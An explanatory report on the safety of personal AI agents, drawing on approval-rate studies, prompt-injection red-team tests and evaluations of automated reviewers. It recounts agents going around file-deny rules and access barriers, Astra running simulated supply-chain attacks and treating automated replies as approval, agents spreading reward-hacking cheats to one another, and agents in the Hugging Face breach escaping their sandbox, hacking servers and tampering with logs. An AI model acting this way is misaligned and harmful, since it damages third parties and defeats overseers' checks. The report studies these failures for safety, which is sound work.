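Additional checks help more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one attack in ten. Only one attack in a hundred gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten still does if the same tricks fool both. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic keeps the classifier from seeing what the agent reads, because an attacker who has fooled the agent must still get past a model that never received the attack.

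OpenAI uses a similar mixture for the persistent agents it runs internally, combining sandboxes, auto-review, separate agent identities and records of what the agents do.

### Writing your own rules

Users can add their own limits. Dots have a Custom Rules feature, and Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends giving a dot instructions before it starts work. The reviewer is happy to let an AI assistant find a better deal on internet service, but not to let it sign up for one.

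That is a sensible rule, and a similar one would have stopped the three-year insurance contract. But the household has to think of the rule first, and few people would think to mention the length of an insurance contract when they set up an agent to pay the water bill.

A rule can also fail without anyone noticing. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a rule meant to keep Claude Code out of certain files. Because of a single full stop in a settings file, the rule applied to the wrong collection of code. Claude went around the rule more than once, told Bell Main it had done so, and apologised. Bell Main was building a course on secure programming at the time, so someone with no technical background is unlikely to do better, although a rule in plain English avoids the punctuation problem.

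Other users write rules that let too much through. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had given some commands standing permission to run. Many of these permissions allowed practically anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

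### How carefully do people approve requests?

If an agent rarely asks for approval, its user may discover a mistake only after the money is gone, but if it asks often, users may approve everything without reading it, as Feng and colleagues feared. The best evidence on how people handle this tradeoff comes from programmers using Claude Code, which for a long time asked before running commands or changing files.

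Users approve nearly all of agents' requests for approval. Anthropic first put the share at 93%, and by August 2026 its figure was 97%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security commentary, treated the earlier figure as an admission that human approval wasn't working as a safeguard.

That number alone doesn't show that people are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%, and no one attributes that to inattention. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to say no to some things. This is slightly better evidence of how careful they are, but a programmer may reject a plan because it is ugly or slow rather than dangerous.

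Much better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic paid for, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

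Anthropic reports that human reviewers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

But the testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Most people would probably check a payment from their own bank account more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because customers like an agent that interrupts them less. But the testers got worse as the session went on, which looks like ordinary fatigue rather than an effect of low stakes, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

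In practice, people give agents more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber reports that this rose to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls this "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may simply have been changing a default they never liked.

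Some of that trust is surely deserved, because the agents have improved and people learn which jobs they do well. But trust will also grow if an agent makes mistakes that nobody notices, and people who have stopped reading requests will notice fewer mistakes.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Muse and dots. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while a household might get three or four, few enough to read. The number could grow, though. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, wrote within days of the launch that he was using his dot "more and more".

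### Approving without seeing what the agent read

Even a careful user can check only what the confirmation request shows. Suppose a household owes its plumber $380. A thief sends a convincing invoice with a different account number, and the agent asks, "Pay the plumber $380?" The name and amount are right, so the user says yes, and the agent sends the money to the thief even though it has followed its confirmation policy.

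To catch this, the user would need to know that the account number came from a message that arrived this morning from a new address. They could find out by opening the emails and comparing the invoices, but then they would be doing the agent's job. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, complains that dots hide their reasoning. Karo worries that beginners won't learn much, but hidden reasoning also makes a suspicious payment harder to spot.

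A reviewer built like Anthropic's could miss the false invoice too. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier sometimes can't distinguish details the agent looked up, such as the number of a computing job, from details it made up. The company accepts this in exchange for better resistance to injection. A classifier with the same limits couldn't distinguish the plumber's account number from the thief's. Ordinary software could do better than either a language model or a tired human by comparing the account number with the one from the last payment and holding the money if they differ.

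Approval is much more useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. A household that is moving in the spring, for example, needs only the question "Sign a three-year contract with the insurer?" to spot the problem. Approval therefore protects fairly well against an agent that misunderstands what its user wants, but poorly against a thief who has deceived the agent. In both cases, it creates a record that the user agreed, which may matter in deciding who bears the loss.

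### Letting software approve the routine actions

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that software should take over most approvals. Trębacz and colleagues say constant approval requests make people less safe, because users get frustrated and switch off the restrictions, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. In the OpenAI example, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of the 10,000 actions, while auto-review did so for three.

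Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. For those users, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is no reviewer, so even an imperfect automated check is an improvement.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is more suggestive than conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work. If so, those sessions would contain more harm regardless of how well manual approval worked. The figures also depend on grading by a model.

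Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and Anthropic says the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action properly. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves. Kai, an engineer and one of the customers in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

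Kai's arrangement seems about right for a household too. Software can approve searches, filing and the login to the water company's website, while people keep the decisions about money, contracts and private documents. OpenAI's approval rule for ChatGPT Wallet already works this way for purchases. The arrangement depends on approval requests staying rare. A family will probably read two requests a week, but if its dot makes every small purchase, they will soon approve the requests without reading them.

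How much is left to the user also depends on the default settings. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for Claude Code users on its individual and Team plans. In late October, it began extending this default to most Claude apps. Large organisations got more time before the Claude Code change so that their administrators could review it. Individual users who want to approve each action now have to change the setting.

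## How well do the protections hold up in tests?

In OpenAI's own tests, dots never obeyed a malicious email written by an automated attacker. But when nobody was attacking them, they sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, more often in longer series of tasks. Most of the evidence comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots launched with, and from an appendix about dots that OpenAI added on launch day. The tests are unusually detailed, but OpenAI designed most of them, and two outside organisations got less reassuring results from the same model.

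### Malicious emails

An agent that constantly reads its user's inbox will eventually read an email from an attacker. OpenAI tested how dots respond to such emails using GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming system that writes attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the dots' confirmation policy, the task and descriptions of the tools, which is more information than most attackers would have. GPT-Red then wrote emails from realistic senders, meant to get dots to disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments.

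In the bulk version of the test, each run sent a dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. OpenAI completed 100 runs, and none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged the suspicious request, held off on the risky action, and told the user or asked what to do.

An inbox where a third of the messages are attacks is unusual, and it may make the test easier, because a dot that has just caught twenty fakes might be more suspicious of the next one. OpenAI's iterative version avoids this problem by sending each new draft of an attack email to a dot that hasn't read the earlier ones. GPT-Red writes one email, gets back the dot's response, including its use of tools, and rewrites the email to work better. OpenAI ran 100 of these chains, with 2,638 valid attempts, and again recorded no successful attacks.

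Human attackers did a little better. Red-teamers from inside and outside OpenAI posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and every attempt to send data from an openai.com address to a gmail.com address failed. Some attacks did work, but OpenAI writes that these typically took a lot of setup, plus either a very permissive instruction from the user or advanced techniques across several services, and that they were often hard to reproduce. Changes to the confirmation policy fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, but the company was still working on known vulnerabilities when it launched dots.

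Very permissive instructions are not unusual. "Handle our bills" is already quite permissive, and some people will tell a dot never to bother them.

### What zero failures can show

The true failure rate could be above zero even though none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. If each email had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)^16,600. That is 5% when p is about 0.018%, so a perfect score would be unlikely if the true rate were higher. Statisticians call 0.018% the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this bound.

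At a rate of 0.018%, about 1,800 of every 10 million attack emails would succeed. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 16,600 tests without a successful attack are too few to rule out 1,800.

The emails weren't independent, though. All 166 attacks in a run went to the same dot, working in the same simulated inbox. If something shared across the run decides whether attacks work, such as how loosely the user worded the instructions, the 166 emails are more like one repeated test than 166 separate tests. In the extreme case, OpenAI effectively ran only 100 tests, and the bound on the success rate is about 3%, or up to 300,000 successes per 10 million attacks. The right bound lies somewhere between 0.018% and 3%, but we can't tell where from the published results. For the iterative version, the bound is 0.11% if every attempt counts separately and 3% if every chain counts once.

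Even the 3% figure applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attacks may differ from GPT-Red's. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train Astra to resist injection, so the test attacks may have been much like those Astra was trained on.

A real thief could also keep trying for much longer than the iterative chains, which averaged 26 attempts each. Someone who pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT Plus gets a dot of their own and can send it malicious emails for weeks until one works. They could first build trust by sending several months of genuine-looking invoices from the same address, or spread the attack over an email, a calendar invitation and a website. Once they have an email that works reliably, they can send it to everyone.

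The risk from that kind of attacker depends on whether one reliable attack exists and how long it works before OpenAI notices and blocks it, so the average success rate of many different emails isn't very informative. The automated tests are good evidence that such an attack is hard to find, but they can't rule one out.

### Gray Swan's attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, got a less favourable result when it tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from the early 2026 rounds of its IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, and aim to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

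The results differ from those of the dots tests partly because attempts were counted differently. Gray Swan's figure is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, while OpenAI counted each email separately. If every attempt had the same chance of working, an 8.5% chance over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt.

But at a 0.6% success rate, about 100 of the 16,600 emails in the bulk test should have succeeded, and none did. So something else must have made the dots test easier for the defender. Gray Swan started with attacks it had selected, whereas GPT-Red had to write its own. Gray Swan's scenarios also include coding and computer use, which offer an attacker more openings than an inbox does. And dots had a confirmation policy written for them, which seems to have helped, since they often stopped to ask. Running Gray Swan's attacks against dots would show how much each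 of these differences matters.

In another of OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, GPT-Red attacks Astra itself rather than dots. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was only about threefold. The two tests measure success differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if some of Astra's progress came from adapting to GPT-Red's attacks in particular.

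An average of 8.5% could mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable, or that most are safe and a few nearly always fail. The second possibility would be better for most users, but it would also help thieves because they can choose which scenarios to attack.

### Mistakes without an attacker

OpenAI also tested how often Astra does harm while trying to do its job. It gave the model tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, easily confused files or complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the rates of what OpenAI calls "misaligned outcomes", which are unintended results such as a payment nobody approved.

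| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

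OpenAI designed these tasks to make models fail, so the 3% failure rate can't be applied to household errands. The comparison between models is more useful, and Astra is clearly much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The confirmation policy cut the older model GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half, but it barely changed Astra's and didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. One likely explanation is that Astra already stops before actions it recognises as risky. Its remaining mistakes would then be cases where it doesn't see a reason to ask, and a rule about when to ask can't do much about those. If that's right, further gains will have to come from the model's judgement or from a separate check.

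Dots were tested on a harder subset of the same tasks, with their own confirmation policy. Severe misaligned outcomes occurred in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than with Astra in the Codex harness.

Astra does less well when something blocks its work. In one test, OpenAI checked whether it looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" errors. It did so in about 17% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Astra more simulated time, from four minutes up to a year, made little difference. Most of these barriers were low-stakes, and the test left out the outer safeguards that would stop some attempts. But Astra never tried to get around a refusal from auto-review, either in Codex or as a dot. These refusals include a reason and a warning not to try anything similar, which may be why they work much better than an error message.

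### Long-running work

A persistent agent has to notice when its permission changes. OpenAI tested this in 49 episodes where something changed partway through a task, such as someone withdrawing permission. Dots responded properly in 45 (91.8%), including all 17 in which the change was explicit. OpenAI says the four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot could do.

These samples are small. Passing all 17 tests is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 16%, and failing four of 49 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

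In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks in the same environment. Each series had an initial task, five or ten intervening tasks, and a final one. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anybody telling it, so it had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate scope violations in 8.6% of the series with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten.

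OpenAI's examples of a moderate violation are carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. A household's dot might read in an email to an estate agent that the family plans to move, then mention this to the insurer while asking about a renewal. Most people would be annoyed but not much worse off, although an insurer might use that information.

More tasks give a dot more chances to go wrong, but if each task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate only from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the increase could be chance, or a longer history could make each new task riskier because the dot has more old information and permissions to misapply. This is the most worrying result in the appendix, because twelve tasks is a short series for an agent that people expect to keep for years. In the longer series, results improved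 when OpenAI set an explicit budget for how much the model reasons, so spending more on computing may fix part of the problem.

These tests suggest that dots are good at respecting stated limits but worse at inferring unstated ones. This is a problem for families, who leave most of their limits unstated. A company might have a written policy on who can approve a three-year contract, but a household almost certainly doesn't.

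In a further test, OpenAI sent dots misleading notifications designed to make them draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions. The dots did neither in any of the 151 tasks, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2%.

### Testing the reviewer

OpenAI measured how often auto-review lets bad actions through and how often it stops good ones. For bad actions, it took records of real work by its employees' dots, with identifying details removed, and had Astra edit each record so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission from a message. OpenAI made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem, including unapproved spending and disclosure of private data, and counted how many the reviewer caught. For good actions, it replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees and counted how many the reviewer refused.

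The cases are based on real work, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. But 30 cases per category are too few to reveal rare failures. A reviewer that caught all 30 could still be missing nearly one in ten overall. OpenAI also made the cases difficult and often borderline, so it doesn't expect a perfect score.

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from programming tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had Astra continue from there while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns, about one in 1,600, as severe, meaning a reasonable user wouldn't expect the action and would strongly object to it. That was roughly half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

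In one of the flagged cases, a user wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every action available in its connected services, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. In another case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. If household errands carried the same risk as these programming tasks, which is a big assumption, an agent that did ten errands a day would do something like this about twice a year.

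All these results are for GPT-6 Astra as it was in September. OpenAI has since moved some of the dots' work to smaller models, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The September scores are therefore only a rough guide to the dots people use in December.

### The UK government's tests of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before its release. Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets when they were only supposed to complete a cybersecurity exercise. To find out whether Astra would do the same, AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so Astra's actions did not affect any real system.

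According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented fake identities, made useful contributions to open-source projects to win the developers' trust, and then tried to get harmful code accepted. The figure most people heard, 29.2% of simulations, comes from Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The system card gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 samples (12%), for exercises whose rules didn't mention the internet. When the rules more explicitly prohibited internet use, the number fell to 2 of 500.

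The drop from 12% to 0.4% fits the results for dots, where Astra also did much better once somebody had stated the limit. But this test was a hacking exercise, which nobody will ask a household agent to complete, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

Asking the user for permission is a weak protection if an agent can treat an automated reply as approval. AISI found that Astra tried to ask the user before certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its written reasoning shows that it had recognised the replies as automated.

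OpenAI had run a similar test, with a very different result. It took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added a tempting target outside the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't prove Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's results show that the caution was justified. The same caution applies to the zeros in the dots appendix.

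Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in it. This could skew the results in either direction, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it has concluded that nobody can get hurt. AISI doesn't yet know how much the suspicion affected Astra. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's behaviour is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes good results harder to trust.

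### Agents that learn from each other

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but dots often delegate parts of a job to other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that this can change how models behave. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid assigned programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. The honest options were to submit correct code that failed the test or to report the fault.

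When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated, compared with 94% when they could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In some experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that could read those cheats in the record then cheated too.

A reviewer like auto-review might therefore block a bad action and still leave a description of it where other agents can copy it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat influences other agents partly by signalling permission and partly by showing them how to cheat, and that a rejected cheat still shows them how. The harness might prevent this by deleting rejected attempts from whatever the agents share. Warnings reduced cheating in one experiment. A single planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after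 a second warning.

Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had read an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. This suggests that persistent agents are safer when they pass on short notes than when they keep the whole history.

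It isn't clear how far these results apply to personal agents. Every task was a programming problem with an impossible test, and many of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an older OpenAI model. The results also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had read a teammate's accepted cheat.

### Getting easy things right every time

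An agent can also fail because its model makes a simple mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated runs and four similar versions of each question. The best score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

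Small error rates compound over an agent's steps. Paying the insurance bill took six steps. If each had a 97% chance of going right, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed only 83% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary bills, because Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, and because an agent can check its work. They also tested single questions, not agents. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and an agent that works through a browser may have to read many screens.

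### Can anyone fix prompt injection for good?

In December 2025, several well-informed people thought that prompt injection probably could not be fully prevented. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. According to The Record, he also mentioned a proposed solution that its own author admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

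OpenAI said something similar that month about its Atlas browser, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates close to zero. They designed new attacks for each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier tests had used fixed attacks that took no account of the defence, which made the defences look far stronger than they were.

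The 2026 results answer some of this and show that training made a real difference. In OpenAI's iterative test, the attacker had the dots' confirmation policy and could adapt after every failure, but it still did not succeed. That test was much more demanding than the ones Nasr and Carlini's team criticised. Gray Swan's figures also fell by about two thirds from one OpenAI model to the next.

David C claimed that nobody can guarantee a complete fix, and a lower attack success rate doesn't contradict that. Nor do repeated success rates of zero for one automated attacker, especially when human red-teamers found attacks that worked. On present evidence, prompt injection seems likely to become something like card fraud, which banks have made rare but which still costs a great deal in total.

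Whether that is reassuring depends on what one successful attack could do. An 8.5% chance of success in 15 attempts might be tolerable for an agent that can only read a shopping list, but it would be alarming for one that can empty a current account. Better test results can therefore justify giving agents somewhat more access, but there is still a case for limits that hold even when the model has been fooled, such as a cap on payments to new accounts.

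### Who publishes their results

Outsiders can find flaws in OpenAI's tests because OpenAI published them. Most agent developers haven't given outsiders that chance. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that only four had system cards covering the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Developers reported capability test scores for nine.

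Tests of the underlying model can't fill this gap, because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model supplies its own harness and confirmation policy. Providers of business platforms disclosed especially little. They mostly treated safety as data security and compliance with standards. That information is useful, but customers can't learn from it how often the agent makes mistakes such as paying the wrong invoice.

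Dots came out too late for the index, but OpenAI's appendix discloses much more about them than developers have disclosed about most agents in the index. The appendix's results can't be applied to Muse, which has a different model and harness.

Publishing test results also has a downside for developers. Astra's supply-chain attacks made headlines because OpenAI let AISI test the model and both reported what happened. A developer that commissions no such test avoids those headlines, so its agent may look safer to customers who go by the news.

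## What has gone wrong when agents acted in the real world?

The worst incidents so far involved agents that companies were training or testing. Agents on sale to the public have also done harm, from deleting customers' databases to inviting a stranger to a user's building, but on a smaller scale. Critics often cite the research incidents as a reason to distrust the products. OpenAI responds that its products have safeguards its research agents lacked. That response is fairly convincing for the best-known case, the July 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face, but less so for some of the others.

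*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as what a developer trained the model on; contextual factors, such as a prompt injection; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the household example, the stolen bank statements would have a contextual cause and the unwanted three-year contract a cognitive one. Security agencies focus mostly on prompt injection, but very few of the public cases involve an attacker.

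### A stranger at the door

In September, Matt Robb let Muse handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the building and waited. Robb learned about it only afterwards, from Muse (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes what appears to be the same sale. In that account, the item was a keyboard, the price was bad, and the buyer drove half an hour and left angry without it.

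David Singleton, of Meta's AI division, replied that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said Meta had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission.

The screenshots are good evidence that Muse gave out the address, but they don't show whether Robb had authorised it, and Sood sensibly leaves both possibilities open. Meta's eventual finding may not settle much either, because a permission log records what a user approved, which may be quite different from what the user understood. If the log shows that Muse asked "Share pickup details with the buyer?" and Robb tapped yes, then Muse asked correctly, but Robb could still have been honestly surprised when a stranger came to his building that afternoon.

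The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which teaches digital security to journalists, also mentions a technology columnist who reported that Muse had opened his Messages app and read his private messages without explicit permission. Such access could expose a journalist's source. The foundation says Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they change a setting.

Meta had some warning of this kind of trouble, since Sheasha admits that its own staff's trials of Muse didn't always go to plan.

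In August, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice treating the case as an example of an agent doing what its user asked in a way the user never approved. The user could at least have set stricter rules, but the other customer had never used an agent and had no say in what this one did. Neither did the buyer who spent an hour driving to Robb's building and back.

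### Has anyone lost money to a prompt injection?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a personal agent's user losing money to a prompt injection. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories about AI harm, but its classifications are inconsistent about whether prompt injection has already caused harm. OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classes one article as describing a hazard, with no harm yet, and another on the same subject as describing actual incidents, such as agents sending unauthorised emails.

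The absence of confirmed losses is mildly reassuring, and it fits the test results, in which attacks on dots rarely worked. But criminals have had less than three months to practise on Muse and dots, and this kind of theft would be hard to recognise. The household that paid the plumber's false invoice would discover the problem weeks later, when the plumber asked for the money, and would probably report ordinary invoice fraud. The bank's records would show that the customer had authorised the payment, but not that an agent had read the invoice.

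### Deleted files and databases

A more mundane risk for businesses is that an agent destroys something they need. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports from July that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire working databases without consent. The OECD attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting instructions and permissions, and classes the harm as real and significant.

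An AI system wrote that assessment from press coverage, so it carries much less weight than an investigation would. The reports are plausible, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took some destructive actions in OpenAI's workplace tests. GPT-6 Astra took none, so the problem may be much smaller in the newer model. A deletion also does more harm to a firm with no backup, which may lose everything, than to one that backed up the night before and loses a day's work.

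Businesses that use AI agents publish very little about such failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared two more anonymously. METR used an AI agent to search for cases and kept only those with enough detail, so it will have missed some. Even so, all the public cases came from the models' developers rather than the thousands of firms that use them. A firm whose agent deletes a database may have to tell customers that their data is gone, but it can easily avoid mentioning the agent.

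### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It didn't know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym in which each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, they left notes for one another on an internal service, reached the internet, and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face, which they guessed might have them. Nobody had told them to do this. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible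 for most of it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also testing, took part.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers download, which would have been far worse. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed.

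The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their notes. An agent that cannot finish its task and hasn't learned to stop keeps trying other methods, including some its developer would never have allowed. The gym assistant did much the same on a tiny scale when the rules prevented it from booking a class.

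Much of the attack didn't even help the agents cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the hidden answer. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't have.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and even tried to tamper with logs.

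Some agents refused to join in. One said the others were doing something "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped because it recognised that it had no authority to attack an outside company. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the message as authorisation and carried on. AISI later found a similar weakness in Astra, which sometimes went ahead on the basis of automated replies.

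OpenAI also had several chances to stop all this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking exercises and decided they didn't need to stop them.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Staff found the next day that agents had taken control of it, and repaired it.
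- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the exercises. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

The next alert that produced any result came on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended and three days after the company announced it.

### Would the product safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI's claims about preventing the breach grew stronger within a week. The technical report of 26 August described "preliminary experiments" in which auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident".

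Those safeguards were indeed off. OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it removed the filters that block hacking requests and ran the agents without the product instructions or auto-review. With the filters on, a customer's agent would probably never have started on the exercises. That would have prevented the breach, but only because the product refuses that kind of job, so it is little evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to look something up or book a class.

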